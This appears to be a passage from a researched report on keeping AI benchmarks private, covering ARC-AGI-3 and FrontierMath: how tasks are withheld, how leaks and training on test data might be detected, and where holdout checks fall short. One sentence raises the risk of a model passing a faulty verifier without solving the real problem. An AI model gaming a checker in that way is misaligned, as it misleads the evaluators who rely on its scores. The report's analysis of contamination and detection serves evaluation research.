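| Full harness, with the board described in text | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Full harness, with the board as a raw 64-by-64 grid | 11.0 | 30.3 |
| Minimal harness, similar to the one for ARC-AGI-3 | 3.3 | 11.3 |

Opus 5 scored about a third more than Opus 4.8 with the board in text, nearly three times as much with the raw grid, and more than three times as much with the minimal harness. Its big gain on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore have come partly from reading large grids better, which the text version of Witness hardly tests.

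This makes the gap between the two tests less suspicious but does not settle the dispute. A model could improve on both tests through broader reasoning, or through practice on ARC-AGI-3 lookalikes, which would teach it to read the 64-by-64 grids that both tests use. The Witness result is more useful for judging whether the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games leaked, because a copy of them would not have given Opus 5 the rules of Ning's games.

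GPT-6 Astra shows a similar split. ARC Prize reported that it scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, about twice Opus 5's July score, but on the first five levels of the private Witness games it scored 27.6, slightly less than Opus 5. This seems to support Ning's view that a model can improve much faster on a famous test than on a little-known one. Over all 20 levels, however, Astra led by 11.3 to 9.4 and finished ten of its 85 runs, while Opus 5 finished two. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score also came from a harness that let it carry notes forward, which may explain part of its lead there.

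A fairer comparison would give both models the same harness and a new family of problems in a format neither developer had seen. If Astra or Opus 5 still made a large gain over its predecessor, practice on ARC-style games would be a poor explanation for it. A small gain would be harder to interpret, because the model might be reasoning better but struggling to read the new format.

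## How does ARC Prize keep its tasks private, and has it worked?

The ARC Prize Foundation sends hidden puzzles to the AI companies whose models it tests, then reuses the puzzles. François Chollet, who devised the first ARC puzzles in 2019, founded the nonprofit with Mike Knoop in April 2024. The foundation has reported no confirmed leak, but its tests have not stayed difficult for long. On ARC-AGI-3, its set of small games, the best score rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 100% in November.

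Although people make ARC's tasks by hand, most of the foundation's precautions would also be useful for a hidden generator.

### Three sets of tasks

ARC Prize divides each test into three sets and controls who receives each one.

| | Public | Semi-private | Fully private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 training tasks and 120 evaluation tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games |
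| Who receives them | Anyone | Developers' servers, during tests | A few trusted parties |
| Main use | Research and practice | Scores of commercial models | Final contest scores |

The public part of ARC-AGI-2 is more than four times as large as the two hidden sets combined. Developers may train models on the 1,000 training tasks, according to ARC Prize's documentation for the public tasks, *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, has 110 hidden games and only 25 public ones, which the paper *ARC-AGI-3* says are meant to demonstrate the format.

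Some members of the public, like AI companies, see hidden tasks. Ten people tried each ARC-AGI-3 game at a testing centre in San Francisco, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them could finish. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidate games. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, nobody told them the games were for an ARC test. ARC Prize publicly identifies each game by a four-character code because the game's informal name might hint at the goal.

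An evaluator with a hidden generator also needs people to try its puzzles, to check that they are fair and see how hard they are. But it could then generate new puzzles from another seed, so a tester who talked about the puzzles would reveal only their type.

Detailed results could also reveal something about the games. ARC Prize publishes results for individual games in the public set but only an overall score for the hidden sets, according to Stanford's AIMS Lab, which catalogues test data. The 342 recordings of human play it has released also come from the 25 public games.

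### Testing through an API and testing offline

ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks through APIs and keeps the fully private tasks for its offline contest on Kaggle. Contest entrants submit a complete system, including the model, so no AI developer's server receives the tasks.

This is much safer, but it restricts the test to models that entrants can download and run on the contest's hardware. When ARC Prize awarded its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prizes in mid-2026, the leading entry, from Tufa Labs, used a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. The next two entries used a Google model with 31 billion parameters. ARC Prize could not test GPT-6 Astra on the fully private games in the usual way without sending the games to OpenAI, which would make them semi-private.

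Contestants still receive scores. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to the two ARC contests in 2026, or about 12 per team. So many attempts make a separate set of tasks for the final scores, like the one in the 2025 contest, an important safeguard.

Researchers can also build a system around a commercial model and ask ARC Prize to verify its score. The foundation first checks that the code does not record the tasks or contact unknown services. It then replaces the public tasks with semi-private ones and runs the system itself. ARC Prize rarely accepts a system that would send tasks to an API it does not trust.

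An evaluator with a generator could copy this arrangement, but it would have to put different task families in each hidden set. If both sets contained new instances of the same families, an API test would also reveal the rules behind the offline set.

### The rules for developers

Under the policy in force in November 2026, ARC Prize gives its semi-private tasks only to companies whose commercial API brings in more than $10 million a month. The idea is that a company with so many paying customers needs models that work well in general, which discourages it from tuning them to one test.

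This rule is a weak safeguard. A developer can add ARC-style puzzles to a model's training without making it worse at other work, and has a reason to, since a high ARC score is good publicity. The rule does limit how many companies handle the tasks, but it also excludes small developers from the usual route to a verified score.

Under the policy, developers should not expect repeated tests while they improve a model. If ARC Prize tests a model before its release, it promises to publish the score within 30 days of the release. The promise does not clearly cover versions that a developer has tested but never releases, so readers might not learn how many other versions of a winning model were tested.

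ARC Prize turns off web search and normally gives models no other tools, but it cannot tell whether a developer's own system uses tools behind the API.

Another rule caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the same limit for the systems it displays. But ARC Prize reported GPT-6 Astra runs costing about $17,000 to $48,000, so it evidently makes exceptions for important models.

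If ARC Prize suspects that someone has targeted its evaluation sets or manipulated a result, it investigates with advice from an academic panel. It can remove the score, announce the removal and permanently ban the developer. A ban would embarrass a large company, but ARC Prize would first need evidence of a violation. Its policy allows training on the public tasks and doesn't explicitly forbid making lookalikes of them.

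AI companies also help pay for the tests. In November 2025, ARC Prize announced donations from five AI labs and said the money would not influence its testing. Its policy gives donors no access to hidden tasks. The academic panel reviews the policy and methods but not each result, so outsiders still rely on the foundation's staff to follow the rules.

Finally, ARC Prize plans to release a new version of the test about once a year, so that fresh tasks replace the old ones before those have been sent through too many APIs. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027.

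### Why the hidden games differ from the public ones

A new version helps little if developers can prepare for its hidden tasks by practising on the public ones. In ARC-AGI-2, the public evaluation tasks and both hidden sets have the same format and similar difficulty for people. Their scores are therefore easy to compare, but the public tasks are also good models for synthetic practice tasks. ARC Prize believes that such practice, deliberate or not, has already weakened its first two tests.

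For ARC-AGI-3, the designers therefore gave the hidden games a wider range of mechanics, few of which appear in the public games. A model trained on thousands of copies of the public games will encounter rules in the hidden set that none of those copies contained.

ARC Prize never puts scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. To show how little those scores prove, it released a program that gets 100% on all 25 games by replaying human players' moves.

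Before the launch, an experiment tested whether a more serious solution would carry over to other games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It let a model write code to search the record of its earlier moves, and with it the model solved all three games in about as many moves as people needed. ARC Prize then tested harnesses built for these three games on the full public set, which their designers had not been able to see.

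The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% in a variant of a game called TR87, but in another game, BP35, the model scored zero with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that success with a handcrafted harness on games its designers have seen does not carry over to games they haven't seen.

That conclusion may be too strong. The Decoder called the first game known and the second unfamiliar, but neither is among the three games the researchers were working on. If they had not seen TR87 either, the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. Later results also suggest the idea was useful beyond three games. Alexis Fox, one of the Duke researchers, and her co-authors won first place in the contest's 2026 paper track for a similar method, which gives a model a complete history that it can search with code.

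The experiment still supports keeping some games hidden. An evaluator who had tested only ls20, ft09 and vc33 would have seen a nearly perfect system and missed its failure on BP35. A generator also needs hidden families, because testing on new instances of three known families would not have revealed that failure either.

### What the gap between public and hidden scores can reveal

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on 400 public and 100 semi-private tasks from ARC-AGI-1 and compared the two scores, as its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes. ARC Prize's policy is now to use this comparison to decide whether to accept a new score from an outside system. The public and semi-private scores may differ by up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

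The limits vary because the relative difficulty of the sets differs between versions. In ARC-AGI-1, the public tasks are easier, so ARC Prize expects a higher public score. In ARC-AGI-2, the sets are closely matched. In ARC-AGI-3, according to the policy, the public games are harder, so the semi-private score should be higher.

This reversal changes what a leak would look like. ARC Prize treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign of one, but that makes sense only if the public score is normally higher.

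| What happened | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 gap | Effect on the ARC-AGI-3 gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model trained on the public tasks | Wider | Narrower |
| The semi-private tasks leaked into training | Narrower | Wider |
| The model trained on lookalikes of both sets | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| The model became better at reasoning | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| The model solves nearly everything | Narrower | Narrower |

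If a developer trained on the public tasks and on leaked semi-private ones, both scores would rise and the gap between them might not change.

Chance matters too, especially for the three-point limit. Take a system that can solve half of all ARC-AGI-2 tasks and has trained on none of them. If each set of 120 were an independent random sample, the standard error of the difference between its two scores would be

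√(0.5 × 0.5 / 120 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 120) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points

The system would miss the three-point limit nearly two times out of three. Matching the sets for difficulty helps, but three points is probably still too tight a limit. A system that solves 95% of tasks would still miss it about 30% of the time. A system with no access to leaked tasks can therefore fail the check, while a leak of two or three tasks would change the score too little to notice.

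An evaluator with a generator could make the check far more precise. With 10,000 puzzles in each set and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the gap between the two scores falls to 0.7 points, so a three-point gap would be hard to explain by chance. The evaluator could also draw both sets from the same distribution. ARC-AGI-3's designers made the hidden games different from the public ones, so its gap reflects both overfitting and differences between the games.

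### Are the public games easier or harder?

The size and direction of that difference are uncertain. The April 2026 paper on ARC-AGI-3 says that the public games are deliberately easier for both people and AI, and the hidden ones are "significantly more difficult". By November, the policy called the public games harder than the semi-private set. It gives no reason, and ARC Prize does not appear to have explained the change elsewhere.

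Scores from July fit the paper's account. With the harness ARC Prize then used, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, according to OpenAI. Its official score was 7.8%, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. But both scores are low, and the public set may have become the harder one as models improved. A strong model loses points mainly on the few games it finds hardest, and one failed game lowers the score by 4 points in a set of 25 but only 1.8 in a set of 55. Two or three very hard public games could be enough to make that set look harder.

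The scoring method is another possible explanation. ARC Prize compares a model's moves with those of human players, so a game that is easy for people can set a stricter target for a model. If people finish a level of a clear public game in 10 moves, a model that takes 14 scores only 51% on that level. If people need 40 moves for a level of a more confusing game, a model that takes 44 scores 83%.

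A leak of the semi-private games could also raise scores on them above those on the public games. No published evidence suggests a leak, but one would be harder to notice under the policy's new wording, because ARC Prize now expects the semi-private score to be higher.

ARC Prize has human results for every game in all three sets, so it could narrow down the explanations without revealing any games by publishing the average share of people who finished the games in each set. If people found the semi-private games harder but the best models found them easier, the scoring method or a leak would become more likely explanations. The third-placed entrant in the mid-2026 contest found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden leaderboard, which would be true whichever set is harder.

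### From under 1% to 100%

The table gives semi-private percentage scores for some of the leading models of 2026. The provider's harness uses the developer's own features for preserving a model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize began reporting scores from this harness separately after a dispute with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Month | Model | ARC Prize's harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
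| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The Decoder reported a score of only 0.25% for Opus 4.6 at the launch. It described a stricter human baseline than the April paper did, the second-best of ten players, so a change in scoring may explain the difference. In May, Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score, by GPT-6.2 Astra. On ARC Prize's own harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than Astra, with 81.2%.

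There are good reasons to expect a steep rise even without a leak, although the speed looks suspicious for a test that had been running for only a few months. There was time for a leak, because ARC Prize had sent the semi-private games to several developers by March and GPT-6 Astra appeared in September.

One reason is the scoring formula. Apart from a small allowance for beating the human baseline, the score for each completed level is

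(human moves / model's moves)²

A model that needs twice as many moves as people gets 25%, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%. Halving the number of moves therefore quadruples the score. A model must finish each level to reach the next, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the fifth counts five times as much as the first.

A model that passes half of the levels it reaches and takes twice as many moves as people would have an expected score of about 3%. A newer model that passes 90% of the levels it reaches and takes as many moves as people would have an expected score of about 69%. A developer could achieve this 23-fold increase without seeing any of the games.

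The harness also accounts for much of the rise. GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same games in the same month, and the model's training was identical, so a leak into its training data is a poor explanation for the 37-point difference between them. With the provider's harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A fair comparison over time uses ARC Prize's own harness, on which OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. A leak could still have contributed to this gain, which is smaller but still very large.

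The offline contest is the best evidence that systems can do well on such games without a leak. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, just ahead of the Fields Model team. The runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), puts NVIDIA's third-placed team 11.86 points behind Fields Model, at about 59.3%. If small open models can score 59–73% on unseen games, a leading commercial model's score of 62.7% can be explained without a leak.

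However, the entrants had months to build systems for this test, while ARC Prize asks for commercial models without special preparation. Neither the contest results nor those on the separate Witness games therefore rule out that Astra had practised on similar tasks.

A better test for a leak would use a model that its developer first offered through an API and later released for anyone to run. ARC Prize could run the model offline on the semi-private and fully private games, with the same harness. If an earlier API test had put the semi-private games into the model's training data, the model should do better on those than on the fully private ones. With 55 games in each set, the test would detect only a large advantage, and the foundation would have to know how the two sets compare in difficulty. The test would not work for GPT-6 Astra unless OpenAI let ARC Prize run the model on a machine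 the foundation controlled.

ARC Prize chose annual replacement mainly to stay ahead of gradual leaks, but GPT-6 Astra almost completely solved ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months. Replacing the test is a lot of work. The foundation tried 414 candidate games to get 135, and the designers found that thinking of new games was often harder than programming them. If each of the 486 testers completed one session, their basic fees alone came to at least $56,000.

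A generator would make it easier to replace leaked games, but it would not have kept this test difficult. A model that can work out the rules of 55 unfamiliar games will probably do just as well on new levels of the same games. The evaluator would still have to invent families of games that require something the model cannot yet do.

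## Who could see FrontierMath, and what does its holdout set show?

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research nonprofit Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for it and has most of the answers, an advantage no other AI company has. Epoch AI withholds some answers from OpenAI to check whether OpenAI's models do better on the problems whose answers the company has. The published comparisons show no clear sign of this, but the withheld sets are too small to rule out a sizeable advantage.

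### A sponsor without a name

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems, which it owns, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath on November 7, 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. Epoch AI's paper didn't mention OpenAI. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Epoch AI needed permission to disclose the company's involvement. It had asked before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before presenting its new model, o3, on December 20. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of a 180-problem version, according to the systems-analysis.ru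 reference page *FrontierMath*. The same day, Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper but still didn't say that OpenAI had the problems and solutions.

Many contributors had not known who was funding FrontierMath. Epoch AI had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and to keep the problems out of emails and shared online editors, so they could naturally assume that no AI company would receive the answers. It had told some of them that an AI lab was providing money, but not which one.

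The criticism became public in January 2025. A critic writing as Meemi argued that contributors should have known before deciding to take part that their work might help make AI more capable, according to the news article *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). Carina Hong, a mathematics PhD student at Stanford, objected to OpenAI's privileged access.

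Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised and said the organisation should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with contributors. Epoch AI also admitted that the agreement had not stopped it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they began work.

### What OpenAI promised

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems or solutions. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 in any way. The dates give this some support, because the version on which OpenAI tested o3 was completed on November 26, less than four weeks before it announced the model. However, a smaller version with 119 problems had existed since October.

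Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the o3 score was genuine, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI was still preparing those problems.

Some critics wanted the agreement in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI was keeping its word. A written promise would still have made a breach more damaging to OpenAI if an employee had exposed it.

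Critics also pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. OpenAI could run every experimental model on the problems and keep the changes that raised the score. Its statement about o1 and o3 rules this out for those two models, but the verbal agreement Besiroglu described covers only training.

### Who has the questions and the answers

FrontierMath has four levels of difficulty. Tier 1 problems are roughly as hard as difficult undergraduate or competition problems, Tier 2 problems are at graduate level, and Tier 3 problems resemble early research. Epoch AI added Tier 4 in mid-2025, with 50 problems that can take experts weeks to solve.

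In January 2025, Epoch AI planned to hold out 50 of the original 300 problems, and the final number was 53. The table shows what material from the private problems OpenAI had received by the time of GPT-5.4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Another 12 problems are public.

| | Private problems | Question and answer | Question only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
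| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

Besiroglu at first described the holdout set as unseen by OpenAI, but Epoch AI withholds only the answers in the holdout set for Tiers 1–3. In the Tier 4 holdout set, it also withholds the questions.

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, with many corrections and with five problems removed from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* confirms that OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset, but leaves the details to a separate conflict-of-interest statement. If OpenAI's access to the remaining problems did not change, between 48 and 53 answers in Tiers 1–3 and between 13 and 20 whole problems in Tier 4 are still secret.

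### What a holdout can detect

Suppose a model can solve 40% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, and its developer then trains it on the answers to 237 of them. If the model memorises half of the answers it would otherwise have got wrong, it will score 70% on those problems but still only about 40% on the other 53, and a 30-point gap would be easy to notice.

But OpenAI could also train a model on the 53 questions without having the answers. It could hire mathematicians to solve them, or have a model attempt each one many times and train on the most common answer. FrontierMath answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so a model rarely guesses one correctly, and several attempts that agree are probably right, though they can share a mistake. One Tier 4 author thought that models failed on his problem because they all made the same plausible assumption without trying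 to prove it. Training on answers obtained in either way would raise scores on both parts of the test, so the gap between the two scores would not reveal it.

The Tier 4 holdout is harder to prepare for, though its questions have also passed through OpenAI's systems. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by manually entering the secret questions on the ChatGPT website. It took more care with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, which it ran through another company, Fireworks, for data security. Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI used a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3 instead of all 290.

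Neither holdout can be used to detect preparation for the general style of the test. A developer that commissioned thousands of similar problems with numerical answers would improve its models' scores on every part of FrontierMath, including the holdouts.

### How OpenAI's models did on each part

Epoch AI has published separate results on the two sets for three OpenAI models, in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and the announcement about GPT-5.4. The last column of the table uses Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, to give the probability of a split at least as unlikely as the observed one if the solved problems were spread at random over the two sets.

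| Model | Tier | Solved, answers shared with OpenAI | Solved, held out | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | 22% |

(For GPT-5.4 Pro, Epoch AI published only the percentages, and the counts are the whole numbers that match them.)

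On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had not received. Memorised answers would produce the opposite result. After the GPT-5.2 Pro run, Epoch AI found "no evidence of over-fitting".

That is true, but the result is less reassuring than it looks. The gap for GPT-5.2 Pro is unlikely to be due to chance, and the most likely explanation is that the held-out problems are easier for AI models. If so, a model could benefit from the shared answers and still score higher on the held-out problems. Suppose a model with no access to any answers would solve 15% of the shared problems and 55% of the held-out ones. If the shared answers added ten points, it would score 25% and 55%, the same scores as GPT-5.4 Pro.

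Epoch AI could check this by publishing separate scores on the held-out and shared problems for models from companies without access to the answers. If a Claude model of similar strength also did 30 points better on the held-out problems, the gap would reflect a difference in difficulty. If it did 40 points better, OpenAI's models might have an advantage of about ten points on the shared problems. Epoch AI already tests other companies' models on all the problems, and publishing two percentages per model would not reveal any questions.

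In Tiers 1–3, the gap goes the other way. GPT-5.4 Pro did about ten points better where OpenAI had the answers. Epoch AI reports that this difference is not statistically significant, and the standard error confirms it:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 237 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 53) ≈ 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points

The 95% range for the true gap runs from about −4 to +25 points, so the result is compatible with no advantage or a very large one. A holdout of this size would reliably detect only an advantage of about 21 points or more.

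The holdout set would almost certainly miss the effect of choosing between versions of a model. If OpenAI picked the best of 20 equally good versions by their scores on the 237 problems, luck would raise the chosen version's score by at most about six percentage points on average. The verbal agreement appears to allow this kind of selection.

Mathematicians wrote each FrontierMath problem separately, so memorising the answer to one rarely helps with another. For a holdout comparison to work with a task generator, an evaluator would have to hold out whole task families, not just individual instances.

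Sponsorship is also riskier with a generator, because a sponsor who received its code would gain far more than OpenAI did from the answers to 237 specific problems.

### Two scores for o3-mini

In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini had solved 32% of FrontierMath with tools and at its highest reasoning effort. Its score on Tier 3 alone was 28%, according to the essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI's own tests of o3 and o3-mini gave lower scores than OpenAI's, which could look like evidence that OpenAI had exploited its access.

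Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three more ordinary explanations. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, let the model compute for longer, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI used the 180 problems finished by November 2024, while Epoch AI used the 290 private problems in the version completed in February 2025.

The choice of problems could explain only part of a large difference in scores. A score of 32% on 180 problems is about 58 correct answers. If all 180 stayed in the larger set and the model failed all 110 added problems, it would still score 20% on the full 290.

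A model's FrontierMath score depends partly on how much computation it uses. In Epoch AI's later *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1–3 with the usual limit on the length of its work and 29% with a limit ten times higher. In 32 runs with the higher limit, it solved 46% of the problems at least once. A harness that makes many attempts and can recognise the correct ones could therefore score well above a single run without leaked answers.

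Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's tests of o3 and o3-mini, so it could not say which explanation was right. The two organisations later tried a better arrangement for ChatGPT Agent, a model that can search the web. OpenAI already had the questions, so it ran the model 16 times on Tiers 1–3, and Epoch AI graded the model's answers. This let OpenAI run the test without learning the 53 secret answers.

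ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. Epoch AI attributes this to web search, which no other model in the comparison had and which helps with problems that depend on obscure results. Access to the answers could also explain it. Epoch AI could weigh the two explanations by publishing how many of the 14 were in the holdout set. If the problems were spread evenly, two or three would be in that set.

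### Scores in 2026

FrontierMath was nearly unsolved when it appeared. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on it. The table gives percentage scores for some later models.

| Model | Version of the test | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 1 | – | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | – | 31 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 | 50 | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 87 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 89 | 83 |
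| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | – | 98 |

Some of the increase in scores between the two versions may come from the corrections, since a correct answer gets no credit when the official answer is wrong.

Claude Fable 5's result is the best evidence that high scores don't depend on OpenAI's access. Epoch AI ran the test itself in June 2026, and Fable 5 solved nearly nine-tenths of the Tier 4 problems even though Anthropic had received none of the private answers. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored only about 75%. Access may still have helped OpenAI, since Fable 5 could simply be much better at mathematics.

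OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% for the model, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private Tier 4 problems. The model also solved the last remaining problem that no earlier model had solved, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI had once suggested that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades, but it declared Tier 4 saturated after 14 months.

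Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that last problem, said the model's solution was close to his own. Earlier models had solved two of his other problems with numerical shortcuts he had not intended. The resemblance is a good sign if OpenAI never had his solution. If the problem was one of the 28 whose solutions OpenAI received, the model could also have produced a similar solution because it had learned his. 量子位 doesn't report which set the problem was in.

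The holdout can no longer help answer such questions. When a model fails only one of 41 problems, its scores on the shared and held-out parts must be almost equal, whatever its developer did.

### Problems with no answer to leak

In January 2026, Epoch AI used a grant from Schmidt Sciences to release the pilot version of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of 14 unsolved problems. Mathematicians had tried and failed to solve each of them, so neither Epoch AI nor a sponsor had an answer that could leak.

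The test is possible because some answers are far easier to check than to find. One problem, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, known as M23. Mathematicians believe such a polynomial exists, but no known method can find it. If a model proposes one, a program called a verifier can quickly check whether it has the right symmetries.

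Other problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number. No program can check infinitely many cases, so the verifier runs the model's proposed method on numbers that have no known solution and are too large for a brute-force search. Success on those is strong evidence that the method works in general, though it isn't a proof. Epoch AI tests the verifiers on easier variants that mathematicians have already solved.

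The questions are public, but access to the verifiers costs money. Epoch AI has committed to selling access to anyone on the same terms, and never exclusively. A buyer whose model solves a problem must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed it, and all three share the right to publish the solution. As of July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. Unlike in the earlier arrangement, Epoch AI alone owns the problems, according to its *About FrontierMath*, and OpenAI's competitors can buy the same access.

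A buyer could run a model against a verifier thousands of times and train it on whatever passes. This would make the score on an ordinary test meaningless, but here a correct answer would be a new mathematical result even if it took a million attempts. The main danger is that a model could exploit a faulty verifier and pass without solving the real problem. Epoch AI therefore has a mathematician confirm each solution before adding it to the main results.

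Even so, progress can be hard to judge. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI removed a problem in March 2026 after an AI-generated solution turned out not to be worth publishing. By July, the list had 15 problems, and AI had solved one, which was in the least important of four categories.

This kind of test cannot replace an ordinary score. Once somebody solves a problem, the solution is published and later models can look it up. Epoch AI then retires the problem, so two models released months apart may face different lists. The highest possible score is also unknown, as Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept.

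FrontierMath Erdős, a related test from September 2026, is fully public. It consists of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that further attempts with larger budgets raised Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000.

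All 68 problems were unsolved in August 2026, so a model whose training data ends before then cannot have learned a solution from it. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out every problem solved before their training data ends and compare the models on the rest.

An evaluator could apply the same idea to a generator by having it produce problems with a checking program and no stored answers. Someone who copied the whole system would then find no answers in it, but could still use the checker to train a model on the same families of problems. Also, a solved puzzle would have no value in itself, unlike the solution to an open problem.

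## What does secrecy cost in reproducibility and undetected errors?

When an evaluator hides a test's problems, outsiders can't confirm its scores or find its mistakes. In June 2026, after publishing FrontierMath scores for 19 months, Epoch AI announced that 42% of the problems had contained errors. A hidden generator carries the same risk, and one fault in its code can spoil thousands of problems.

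### What an outsider might want to do

Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model solved 80% of 500 hidden seating puzzles and its predecessor solved 60%. Someone who doubts the result could rerun the test, try to reproduce it on new puzzles, or check whether the puzzles measure reasoning.

| What the outsider wants to do | With the generator's code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same test | Yes, with the original seed and settings | No |
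| Repeat the finding on new instances | Yes, with a new seed | Only on similar puzzles they write themselves |
| Check what the test measures | Yes, by reading the code and studying many instances | Only from published samples and descriptions |

Rerunning a test catches mistakes in how the evaluator ran it. In 2025, Epoch AI meant to run GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting 32 times, but a bug in its software set the model to medium. Epoch AI found the error itself, and the effect was small. With the usual harness, GPT-5 scored 27% at high and 25% at medium.

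A rerun also shows how much of a result is luck. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. With its standard harness, it reported 35.2% for GPT-6 Astra with no reasoning effort and only 17.5% with low effort. Reasoning a little may have hurt the model, or one of the runs may have been unusual. Only ARC Prize can repeat the runs on the semi-private games, and the low-effort run alone cost about $38,000.

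Repeating a finding on new instances is a stronger check, because a result that holds for only one set of 500 puzzles is of little use. Outsiders can attempt this without the generator, as Guanghan Ning did when he tested Claude Opus 5 on his own games. But if their result differs, the reason may only be that the two tests measure different abilities. A new seed from the same generator would avoid that ambiguity.

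To check what a test measures, an outsider has to look for ways to pass it without reasoning. If a flaw in the seating generator put Ben in the last seat 60% of the time, a model could learn to guess that he sits there. Anyone with a thousand puzzles would notice the pattern in minutes, but nobody could detect it from two published samples. Readers can spot the repeated questions in BeyondBench's N-Queens task only because BeyondBench documents how the generator works.

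### The FrontierMath correction

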